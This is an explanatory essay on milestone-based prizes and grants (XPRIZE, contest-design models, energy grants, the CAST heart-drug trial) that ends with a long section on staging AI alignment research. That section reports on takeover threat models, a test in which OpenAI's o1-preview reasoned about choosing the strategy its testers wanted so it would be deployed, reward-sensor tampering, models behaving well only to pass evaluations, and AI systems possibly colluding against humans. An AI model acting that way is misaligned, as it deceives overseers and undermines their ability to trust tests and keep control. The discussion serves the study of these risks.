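The Musk Foundation funded a $100 million contest, XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which began in 2021. The first $15 million in interim awards went out a year later. According to XPRIZE (2022), 1,133 teams applied and 287 met the conditions for an award. Seventy expert reviewers picked the best 60, and the judges then chose 15 to receive $1 million each.

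In Grist's *Elon Musk funded carbon removal prize announces 15 milestone winners*, XPRIZE's chief scientist said that applicants needed a "great idea". They also had to demonstrate a key component and estimate their costs and life-cycle emissions. Some of the winning plans were still vague. Only about half of the winners that capture carbon dioxide from the air seemed to say publicly how and where they would store it.

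In the final, a team had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, after subtracting its own emissions, and keep it out of the atmosphere for at least 100 years. The team could use several sites, but according to XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* it had to demonstrate every step from capture to storage. It also had to calculate its full costs at a million tonnes a year and explain how it could reach a billion.

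The final was therefore also only a milestone. Grist conservatively estimates that the world will eventually need to remove 1.5 to 3 billion tonnes a year, at least 1.5 million times the 1,000 tonnes in the test. The contestants demonstrated removal at the test scale but could support the larger figures only with calculations and plans.

After the 2022 awards, XPRIZE reset the contest. Teams without an award could still win, and new teams could register until December 2023. This makes the results more useful than those of a contest that eliminates teams in early rounds.

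### Which teams removed 1,000 tonnes

XPRIZE (2024) listed 20 finalists. Six had won awards in 2022 under the same or nearly the same names: Heirloom, Project Hajar, NetZero, Takachar, Captura and Planetary. A seventh, Arca, had won as Carbin Minerals. This count takes some judgement because several of the teams were partnerships that changed. Project Hajar, for example, was based in Britain and Oman in 2022 and in Oman and the United States in 2024.

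XPRIZE (2025) gave the $50 million grand prize to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on farmland in India, where the rock draws carbon dioxide out of the air as it weathers. NetZero received $15 million for turning crop waste into biochar, a stable form of charcoal. Vaulted Deep won $8 million for pumping organic waste underground, and UNDO won $5 million for another rock-weathering project. These were the only four finalists to remove more than 1,000 net tonnes, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School Alumnus’ Company Wins XPRIZE in Carbon Removal*. Planetary and Project Hajar got $1 million each for coming closest in the ocean and air categories.

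NetZero was the only main winner with an award from 2022:

| | Teams | Reached the final in 2024 | Won a main prize in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 award | 15 | 7 (47%) | 1 (7%) |
| No 2022 award | About 1,300 | 13 (1%) | 3 (0.2%) |

Teams with an interim award were roughly 30 times as likely to win a main prize as the other 1,300. But most of those 1,300 were never serious contenders, and three-quarters of the early applicants did not meet the conditions for an interim award. It would be fairer to compare the 15 winners of interim awards with the 45 shortlisted teams that did not get one, but XPRIZE did not name those 45 when it announced the awards.

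Among the carbon removal finalists, having an interim award did not predict success. One of the seven teams with an award won a main prize, compared with three of the 13 without. This difference doesn't suggest that the awards did harm, because chance alone would leave the seven with at most one main prize more than half the time. Similarly, in DARPA's 2005 race, experience helped predict who reached the final but not who finished. The $1 million awards may also have helped some teams reach the carbon removal final, which would explain part of the link between winning an award and becoming a finalist.

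The interim awards were a poor guide to which methods would do well. Nine of the 15 went to air and ocean projects, and no team in either category removed 1,000 tonnes. Only one went to the rocks category, for a method that uses mine waste. None went to spreading crushed rock on farmland, although teams using that method won the grand prize and one of the other three main prizes.

A plausible reason is that the final gave teams only a year. A company can get basalt from ordinary quarries and spread it with farm machinery, but capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air requires a new kind of plant. If so, the 2022 judges may have picked ideas that were promising in the long run and misjudged only which ones could remove 1,000 tonnes by 2025.

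A tonne of removal is also harder to verify in some categories than in others. Grist reported in 2022 that there were no established methods for measuring removal by ocean and land projects. David Ho, an oceanographer who reviewed applications for XPRIZE, pointed out that a team that removes carbon dioxide from seawater must also measure how much the sea then absorbs from the air to replace it. He thought many people wrongly assumed that the sea replaced all of it. XPRIZE's chief scientist replied that any single project could be verified, though doing so might be painful and too expensive to repeat as a business. Carbon dioxide captured by a machine is easier to weigh, so the final may have rewarded a large but uncertain amount over a smaller one that was easier to prove.

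### Money raised and firms founded

XPRIZE argues that a prize can succeed even if no one wins it. Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One* reported that when the Moon contest ended without a winner, XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis and chief executive Marcus Shingles pointed to the $300 million the teams had raised, the hundreds of jobs they had created and the first space companies in several countries. They added that if every contest had a winner, "we are not being audacious enough".

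The defence fits one of XPRIZE's two stated aims for the contest, which was to help entrepreneurs build long-term businesses around lunar transport. There is good evidence that some of these firms exist because of the contest. Astrobotic, SpaceIL and the team that became ispace all started in order to compete, and they are the three entrants that later launched landers. Two of the three are still active in the industry. In November 2026 NASA chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). The eight include ispace's American arm and Voyager, which now owns Astrobotic.

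The $300 million is weaker evidence, because it shows that investors funded attempts, not that any of them worked. About $90 million of it went to ispace a month before the contest ended, for two of its own missions. Several of the firms that XPRIZE could count in 2018 also achieved little, including three of the five it had given interim awards. Diamandis and Shingles are right that a foundation running many contests should expect some prizes to go unclaimed. But if an unclaimed prize counts as a sign of ambition, XPRIZE needs some other result that would count as failure. The amount of money raised is unlikely to provide one, since it can only go up.

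XPRIZE made larger claims about carbon removal, saying in 2025 that the contest had laid the groundwork for a $3.9 billion market in durable carbon credits. Its chief executive, Anousheh Ansari, said the industry did not exist before the contest began. That is an exaggeration. Carbfix was already storing carbon dioxide as rock in Iceland when it shared in two of the 2022 awards, and its partner Heirloom had just raised $53 million from investors. Ten days before XPRIZE announced those awards, a group of companies led by Stripe had promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal. Much of the later demand came from corporate buyers, especially Microsoft.

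XPRIZE's more modest claim is that half of the 1,300 or so teams formed to compete. If even a fraction of those teams would not otherwise have existed, the contest brought many people into the field. The interim awards probably contributed little to this, because most teams applied before XPRIZE paid any of them.

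## Models and data on staged prizes, grants and substitute outcomes

XPRIZE's interim awards in its Moon contest could have encouraged the teams that got nothing, by suggesting that a private landing was possible, or convinced them that they had already lost. One contest isn't enough to tell which effect was larger, but economists have built models in which they can calculate both.

### A race that may be impossible to finish

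In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model two teams that must complete Stage A and then Stage B. Nobody knows whether A is possible, but if it is, so is B. Work costs money, and breakthroughs come at random, so a team without one can't tell bad luck from an impossible task. The organiser sees when a team completes A, but the other team finds out only if the organiser announces it. Before the contest starts, the organiser sets an interim award for A, a final prize for B, and a rule for when to announce progress.

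Both teams begin work on A. The longer a team goes without success, the less likely it thinks A is to be possible, and it quits when the expected gain from continuing no longer covers the cost. Suppose both teams start out giving A a 50% chance of being possible, and that a possible A would take a team a year on average. After a year of failure, a team that knows only about its own work puts the chance at about 27%. If a live leaderboard shows that the other team has failed too, the figure is 12%. (The first number assumes that B takes so long that nobody expects a winner yet.)

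If one team completes A and the organiser announces it, the other team learns that the goal is possible, which Bimpikis and colleagues call the encouragement effect, and that it is behind, which they call the competition effect. Whether it stays depends on the final prize. Say that work costs $1 million a year and that B takes two years on average. The leader will carry on for a prize of at least $2 million, the expected cost of B. The team behind needs at least $4 million, because it still has to finish A and may lose the race. If the prize is between $2 million and $4 million, the announcement makes the team behind quit.

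An organiser with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger interim award and a larger final prize. The larger interim award keeps both teams working on A for longer, which makes it more likely that one of them eventually reaches the goal. The larger final prize keeps the second team in the race after the first has completed A, so the winner tends to finish sooner.

### When to announce progress

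The organiser could also keep all progress secret and offer only a final prize. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that, for the same expected spending, this is more likely to produce a winner than a leaderboard with a final prize just large enough to keep the second team competing. But the winner takes longer on average, because one team may give up without knowing that the other has completed A.

A silent period combines some of the advantages of the leaderboard and the secret contest. The organiser says nothing until a fixed date, then announces any progress and pays the interim award to whoever has completed A, splitting it if both teams have. Until then the teams lose confidence slowly, and the announcement can bring good news just when a team is about to quit. In the model, a silent period with a suitable date always beats the leaderboard. It also beats the secret contest if B is very long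 and A looked unlikely enough at the start.

Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations by 10% had a live leaderboard and paid a progress prize once a year. Teams could post results at any time, but most did so close to the deadline for the yearly prize.

If the organiser can't see progress directly, the interim award must also give teams a reason to report it. A team that has completed A may prefer to say nothing, since the news would keep its rival competing, so the award must be worth more to the team than secrecy. The Clay Institute offers no such award for a partial solution.

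Late in a contest, when everyone knows the goal is possible, announcing a leader mostly leads the other teams to quit. If nobody has won an interim award by then, that is good news for the remaining teams, because they know they are not behind.

For a field with a vague goal, the model's least plausible assumption is that B is possible whenever A is. Under that assumption, completing A removes all doubt that the goal can be reached, but three teams won landing awards in the Moon contest and none has landed. Bimpikis and colleagues expect silent periods to remain useful when B is uncertain too, but they have not proved it. If A is a dead end, the encouragement effect will keep teams spending money on it.

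The model also leaves out the reuse of methods, since the second team has to complete A by itself even after the first has done it. In mathematics and the DARPA contests, much of the benefit of publishing a result was that other people could use the method. This is a strong reason to announce early and could easily outweigh the gain from a silent period.

### Hiding a success and sharing the prize

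*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a contest with no milestones, in which the organiser needs just one breakthrough and again nobody knows whether it is possible. Under the obvious design, the organiser pays the whole prize to the first team that succeeds and announces the success at once. Changing only one of these rules does not help. If the organiser hides successes but still pays only the first team, the others worry that somebody has already won. If the organiser announces successes but shares the prize, this mainly encourages work after the breakthrough, when the organiser no longer needs it.

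Changing both rules can help. A team that has failed for months then doesn't know whether its rival has failed too or has succeeded. If the rival has succeeded, the breakthrough is possible and half the prize is still available.

With two teams, hiding and sharing is the better design if a team would keep working even if it knew the other had succeeded. Suppose the prize is $1 million and the breakthrough has a 60% chance of being possible and, if possible, takes a team ten months on average. A team that knew the other had succeeded would expect each month of work to earn it $50,000 from its half of the prize. If a month of work costs $40,000, the formulas of Halac and colleagues give the obvious design a 33% chance of success, with both teams quitting after about four months. With hiding and sharing, the teams work about two weeks longer and the chance rises slightly, to 36%. If a month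 of work cost more than $50,000, the obvious design would be better.

Both models also depend on an organiser who can recognise a success. When experts disagree about whether a result counts, as they still do about some of Hilbert's problems, the other teams learn much less about what is possible from an announcement.

### Grants just above and below the cut-off

XPRIZE's results could not separate the effect of the money from the judges' skill at choosing teams. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, separated them for a US Department of Energy programme that gives small firms grants in two phases. In 2013, Phase 1 paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was sound. Firms that had made progress could then apply for Phase 2, which paid up to $1 million over two years.

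Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants a separate office would fund. Typically, about ten firms competed for one or two grants. Whether the second-ranked firm, for example, got the money was therefore close to chance. Howell compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it. The two groups had similar ages, locations and earlier patents, which supports treating awards near the cut-off as random.

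Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that a Phase 1 grant about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported an increase from 10% to 19%, most of it within two years. The chance that a firm earned any revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

Howell concluded that the grants worked because firms spent them on prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. If investors had instead treated the grant as a mark of quality, the officials' rankings should have predicted which firms did well, but they did not once she allowed for who got the money. One company, Oscilla Power, won a grant in May 2011 to test equipment for generating electricity from waves, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the test work had helped, rather than the official approval.

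So a funder can run a useful first stage without being good at picking winners. The rankings may still have been somewhat informative. Howell (2019) noted in a later report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, that among firms that narrowly missed a grant, the higher-ranked ones went on to patent more. Each earlier award from the department also reduced the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%. Not all grant programmes work this well. Santoleri et al. list several studies of research subsidies that found no effect, and others that found an effect only for some firms.

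### The larger second grant

Howell could not use the same method for Phase 2, because many competitions had only one or two applicants left. She compared winners with losers directly, which should overstate the grant's benefit if officials chose the stronger firms. Even so, her 2014 estimates of its effect on venture funding were tiny or negative, and imprecise. The 2019 report found no clear effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Phase 2 roughly doubled a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when she included firms that had won before.

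About 37% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and the share was 55% among those that raised venture capital within two years. Some had become ineligible because outside investors owned more than half the company, some no longer thought the paperwork worthwhile, and some had seen their idea fail. The estimates therefore mostly describe firms that still needed public money, and don't show that large grants are useless in general. Judging one stage by how many teams enter the next can also be misleading, because a funder who did that here would have counted some of the most successful firms as dropouts.

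In 2012 the department spent $112 million on 111 Phase 2 grants, enough for about 750 more Phase 1 grants. Howell did not recommend shifting the money to Phase 1, partly because the prospect of a Phase 2 grant attracts firms to Phase 1.

In 2018 the US Air Force began to run open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need, alongside its usual competitions on tightly specified topics. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that winning an open award made it more likely that the military would adopt the firm's technology and that investors would fund the firm. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either. Open competitions attracted different firms, but open awards also did more for firms that entered both kinds. A precise milestone can therefore be a poor choice if the organiser doesn't yet know what it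 needs.

The Air Force could at least check whether it had adopted a technology. Howell had no data on whether anyone used the technologies funded by the energy grants, so she used venture funding and patents as proxies. Cohen et al. (2026), who reviewed the grant programme across several agencies, point out that measures of commercial success must allow for the long time biomedical products take to develop. Investors' money is a reasonable proxy for a promising product, but firms can become better at raising money without becoming better at producing energy.

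### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because waiting to see whether patients die takes years. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, early beats. The drug flecainide suppresses those beats very well. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* cites a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single dose stopped all the extra beats for between an hour and a day.

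The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and whose heart attack was between six days and two years earlier. Doctors first tried the drugs on them, and only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison, so everyone in it had already reached the milestone.

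According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients then received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9).

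*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply left by the heart attacks. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which can trigger a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart even after the extra beats have stopped. Those beats were largely a sign of the damage, which the drugs did not repair.

### What makes a valid substitute

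In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when an early measure can replace the final outcome in a trial. The basic requirement, as *Informed decision-making* explains, is that a valid test for a treatment effect on the early measure is also a valid test for an effect on the final outcome. In practice this comes down to three conditions:

- The early measure predicts the final outcome.
- Among patients with the same early measure, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome.
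- If the treatment changes the early measure, it also changes the average risk of the final outcome.

The second condition is the hard one to meet. Prentice wrote it as λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the patient's record on the early measure up to that time, and Z is the treatment.

Extra heartbeats met the first condition but not the second. The drugs reduced the number of extra beats, so they would have lowered the death rate if a patient's risk of death had depended only on that number. The death rate was higher among patients on the drugs, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

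A correlated measure can help doctors identify patients in danger, but to choose a treatment they need a valid substitute for the outcome. Similarly, teams that pass a milestone may be more likely to reach the goal, but helping other teams pass it does not necessarily bring the goal closer. CAST is a harsher example than most cases of Goodhart's law, because the outcome got worse as the measure improved.

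Checking Prentice's conditions takes a lot of data. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested whether survival for two or three years without the cancer progressing could stand in for survival to five years. Among patients with the same early result, the choice of treatment had no statistically significant effect on five-year survival, so the measure passed. But a trial can miss a real difference, and the early result might not predict survival for a new drug with different side effects. The check also required five-year survival figures.

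A field with a vague end goal has no such figures. It can usually only check an early milestone against a later, measurable one, as Howell did with venture funding. Whether the later milestone brings the field closer to its goal remains a matter of judgement.

It can still detect some bad milestones. "Good health" is a vague goal too, but the CAST researchers did not have to define it, because nearly everybody agrees that an early death is a failure. Researchers in other fields could choose an outcome that almost everyone would count as a failure, and check whether it becomes more common as teams improve on the milestone. An increase would be a good reason to drop the milestone, though the lack of one would not prove that the milestone leads to the goal.

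## Attempts to divide the alignment goal into stages

AI alignment researchers have no equivalent of five-year survival to check their early measures against. The goal of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend also does not specify whose intentions count, how capable the systems are, or how certain people must be that the systems are aligned.

### What would count as a solution

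Developers and users often want different things, and both may want something that harms everyone else. Even when it's clear whose intentions matter, people can disagree about whether a system went against them. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked this back. A milestone such as "six months without misaligned behaviour" would therefore need someone to decide whether each incident counted as misaligned.

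The required standard also depends on how much power people plan to give the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described two targets. One is an AI with exactly the right values, which people could safely leave to run the future without correcting it. The other is a "corrigible" AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but still lets them correct it or switch it off. He thought researchers confused themselves by switching between the two.

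The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a less demanding goal. In his account, people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents, avoided a takeover by them, and gained the main benefits of superintelligence, partly from those same agents. The agents don't have to share human values, as long as people can keep them under control and get good work out of them. Carlsmith also accepts a second-best outcome, "costly non-failure", in which people stay in control but give up some of the benefits, for example by never building such agents.

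Researchers have not agreed on how much certainty is enough. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance would be about 10% over ten generations and 63% over a hundred. A developer also needs to know both whether its methods worked on the current system and whether they will work on the next one, and good evidence for the first can be poor evidence for the second.

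### A machine that makes diamonds

In the mid-2010s, researchers at MIRI proposed a milestone that avoids the question of whose intentions count. They asked whether anyone could write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would reliably turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond has a physical definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so nobody has to settle what people value. Because computing power is unlimited, the program can be arbitrarily capable, so most of what remains unsolved is alignment.

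The task is still hard. If the program gets a reward whenever a sensor detects diamond, it may learn that tampering with the sensor is easier than making diamonds. If the programmers define diamond in terms of atoms instead, the program may discover that atoms are made of smaller particles and then need a rule for identifying carbon in its new model of the world. The program may also write a more capable successor, which has to keep the same goal.

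MIRI's researchers pointed to chess as a precedent for solving an idealised version of a problem before the practical one. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, by searching every line of play to the end. It took until 1997 for a computer to beat the world champion in a match, also by searching, but with many shortcuts.

Nobody could run a program that needs unlimited computing power, so the test would have to be an argument that convinces experts, and nobody has produced one. The main objection is that a solution might not carry over to real systems. Developers train modern AI models on data and don't write down a goal for them, so a correct way to write down "make diamonds" might be of little use. MIRI replied that anyone who can't solve the easy version doesn't understand the hard one. That is probably true, but engineers have often built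 things that worked before anyone understood them, such as steam engines, which came before thermodynamics.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would shift its focus to policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders would prefer a global pause in frontier AI development, followed by work to enhance human abilities so that more capable people can work on alignment.

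### Carlsmith's waystations

In Carlsmith's model, a developer must keep its capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) within its safety range (which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely). Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation identifies where it ends, and capability restraint keeps the developer from going past that point. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it by, and the self-control to wait until it has gone.

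His intermediate milestones, which he calls waystations, are goals that would make the rest of the path much easier. They include:

- a global pause on frontier AI, or a ban on one kind of system, such as autonomous general agents
- enhanced human labour, for example from computer emulations of human brains, which would inherit human motivations
- safe use of AI that falls short of superintelligence, especially as automated alignment researchers
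- a way to prove safety properties of AI systems formally, or a large advance in understanding how they work inside
- much better forecasts and tests of AI risk

The list is unordered, like Hilbert's, and Carlsmith suggests working on many of the items at once. Most have no stated test for whether they have been achieved. It would be fairly easy to tell whether governments had agreed on a pause, but someone would have to judge whether there had been "a large advance" in understanding AI systems. The items also differ in what they achieve. A pause gives researchers time without making any system better aligned, so it only helps if they use the time well. Carlsmith acknowledges that each waystation still needs a plan for what comes next.

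He also thinks that since nobody controls how hard the technical problem is, people should improve their chances across the range of possible difficulty levels rather than aim for methods that work however hard alignment turns out to be. For example, he thinks a project that insists on "provably safe" systems may neglect ordinary methods that would help more.

### Ten levels of difficulty

The alignment difficulty scale, which dates from 2023, orders those possibilities. Each level is a hypothesis about which methods will be enough.

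| Level | What is enough to align advanced AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding reckless or badly chosen training objectives |
| 2–3 | Human feedback in training, or AI feedback based on written principles |
| 4–5 | Human supervision with AI help, and AI research into better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also uses tools for inspecting a model's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
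| 8–10 | A theory worked out in advance, or, at the very top, nothing |

The levels describe how difficult alignment might turn out to be, so researchers can't pass one as a team passes a DARPA test. Work on level 6 is unnecessary if the true difficulty is level 3, and success with level 3 methods solves very little if it is level 8. The scale helps people with different expectations explain why they favour different research, but it doesn't show which expectation is right.

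Success is also harder to check at the higher levels. At the bottom, a developer can learn most of what it needs from scores on tests of truthfulness and from how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Higher up, even long and realistic simulations could be misleading, because a model might behave well only to pass. In 2024 the testing company Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue economic growth above all else, then asked it to choose between strategies for urban development. In one run the model reasoned that it should pick the strategy its testers wanted, so that they would deploy it and it could pursue growth afterwards. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often the behaviour arises by itself, because Apollo gave the model the goal.

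One objection to working through the levels in order is that lower-level methods can do harm if they aren't enough. Better human feedback may hide a model's misalignment while making the model more useful, and companies will then deploy it more widely. Chris Olah, an AI researcher at Anthropic, suggested working on methods slightly beyond the current ones, then moving up. That makes sense if each method is needed to develop the next, or if alignment's true difficulty is probably at a low level. Someone who expects it to be at level 8 has good reason to start with methods near the top of the scale.

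If the methods of level 4 produce AI systems that can safely do the research for level 6, people only have to reach level 4 themselves.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to align superintelligence in stages. It would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run very large numbers of copies to do the remaining work. OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems.

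The plan had three parts. First, the team would find training methods that still work when people can't judge the answers. Its experiments with weak supervisors and strong models were part of this work. It would then check the resulting systems for hidden problems. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods could detect them. OpenAI would consider the plan successful if its evidence and arguments convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety, much as the Clay Institute relies on general acceptance by mathematicians.

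The plan is partly circular, because people have to trust the automated researcher's work on alignment before anyone has solved alignment. Checking research is often easier than doing it, and a human-level system is less dangerous than a superintelligent one, which reduces the problem. But conceptual arguments about future systems are much harder to check than code, and a misaligned automated researcher could do the most damage with such arguments.

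The plan ended before anyone could test it. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% share of computing power it had been promised. This shows how fragile a long plan is inside a company, but it is weak evidence about whether the milestones were good.

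In October 2025 OpenAI announced two new targets: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had met the first. Two months later it estimated that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents had completed 46% of those they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March.

Neither target includes the word "alignment". The 2023 milestone required both human-level research ability and trustworthy results on one particular subject. The new milestones describe only how much research the system can do. An automated AI researcher could work on alignment, but it could equally speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to align. A company could therefore meet the March 2028 target and be further from safety than before.

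### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, like frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The reasoning is that a model that can't do something dangerous needs little protection, so precautions can grow with capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under this policy, covers the risks of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

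When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety requirements in time. The third version, in force since early 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised that change in October. He also objected to a supplementary "frontier compliance framework", which he said had no binding rules for the models a company uses internally. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had needed the flexibility.

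Both have a point. A threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger by 2026, and a company that must stop alone may fall behind less careful ones. But a threshold with no fixed consequence is closer to a forecast than a commitment, and it is easier to revise when it starts to matter. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between one risk report and the next. These changes may be honest corrections, as some of Epoch's changes to its list of open problems were, but they make it harder to tell from the reports alone how close the models have come to the thresholds.

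Reaching one of these thresholds means only that a model has become more capable. The framework then requires better safeguards or a stronger argument that the risk is low, and that argument has to address alignment. Tests of alignment are much less developed than tests of capability. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to score well without being aligned.

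### Low risk for a temporary reason

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. The reviews show what a judgement of "low risk" can be based on.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. METR (2026) came to a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 in March, although it found parts of Anthropic's argument weak.

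In May, METR (2026) found a wider gap between conclusion and evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of automation in the months since the model's release indicated that the model was not capable enough.

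Anthropic's August report covers misalignment in more detail and argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. In principle, each of these alone could keep the risk low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that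 Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they kept all their conclusions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned (a 20% chance), capable of causing one (2%) and able to get past the safeguards (25%), and that these are independent. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model differs only in having an 80% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 4%. A developer that had recorded "risk below 1%" as a milestone would have reached it with the first model and lost it with the second. By contrast, a team in the DARPA contests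 that had built a car able to cross the desert kept that ability when the next contest was harder.

The models' limited capabilities may not provide this protection for much longer. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data than the October review, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. So the argument for low risk estimates is weakening, and it will be harder to tell when it no longer holds.

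### Learning from systems that are too weak to take over

Critics of staging think this problem can't be fixed, because the hardest part of alignment may appear only at the highest level of capability. As long as an AI system can't take over, its failure to do so reveals little about what it would do if it could. The first real test therefore comes with the first system that has a real chance of succeeding. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures and try again, but if this test goes badly, people may not get another chance. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky made this argument central to his case that alignment is so difficult.

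Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a reason to expect a sudden change, which he called the "sharp left turn". As a system becomes more general, its abilities may extend to new situations much better than its training in good behaviour does. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people became clever enough to invent contraception. If AI develops like this, experiments on earlier systems will give reassuring results until shortly before the change, and those results will not apply after it. This is why experiments cannot address level 8 of the difficulty scale.

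The analogy with evolution is imperfect because developers can inspect a system's internals and retrain it if it develops the wrong goals. They can do this repeatedly while the system is still becoming more capable, whereas evolution had no equivalent of either step. Whether inspection and retraining are enough depends on how good the inspection is.

Defenders of staging mostly reply that nobody has better evidence. Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligent system that doesn't exist, and a theory worked out entirely in advance may not describe the systems people eventually build, which was the problem with MIRI's diamond machine. Weaker systems fail in ways that people can study. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks for reward, to improve safety after a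 wave of misalignment incidents. This is how defenders hope iteration will work, since the failures were serious enough to change what the companies did but still left them able to respond.

The argument would be stronger if the companies could show that they had removed the cause of the misbehaviour. Training against visible misbehaviour can make a model behave better, or it can make the misbehaviour harder to see. The heart drugs in the CAST trial also removed a warning sign without removing the danger, and doctors found out only by counting deaths. An AI developer that waited for equivalent evidence would be too late to prevent the harm.

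Carlsmith replies more constructively that people can partly choose how abrupt the final test will be. A superintelligent agent that appeared today might easily take over. But by the time anyone builds one, people may have better computer security, better monitoring and other AI systems to check its power, so that no single system gets an easy opportunity to take over. He admits that this may only exchange one risk for another. If only superintelligent agents can restrain a superintelligent agent, people will depend on the motives of the whole group, whose members might cooperate against humans. He also accepts that the problem may be extremely hard, and objects to strategies that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

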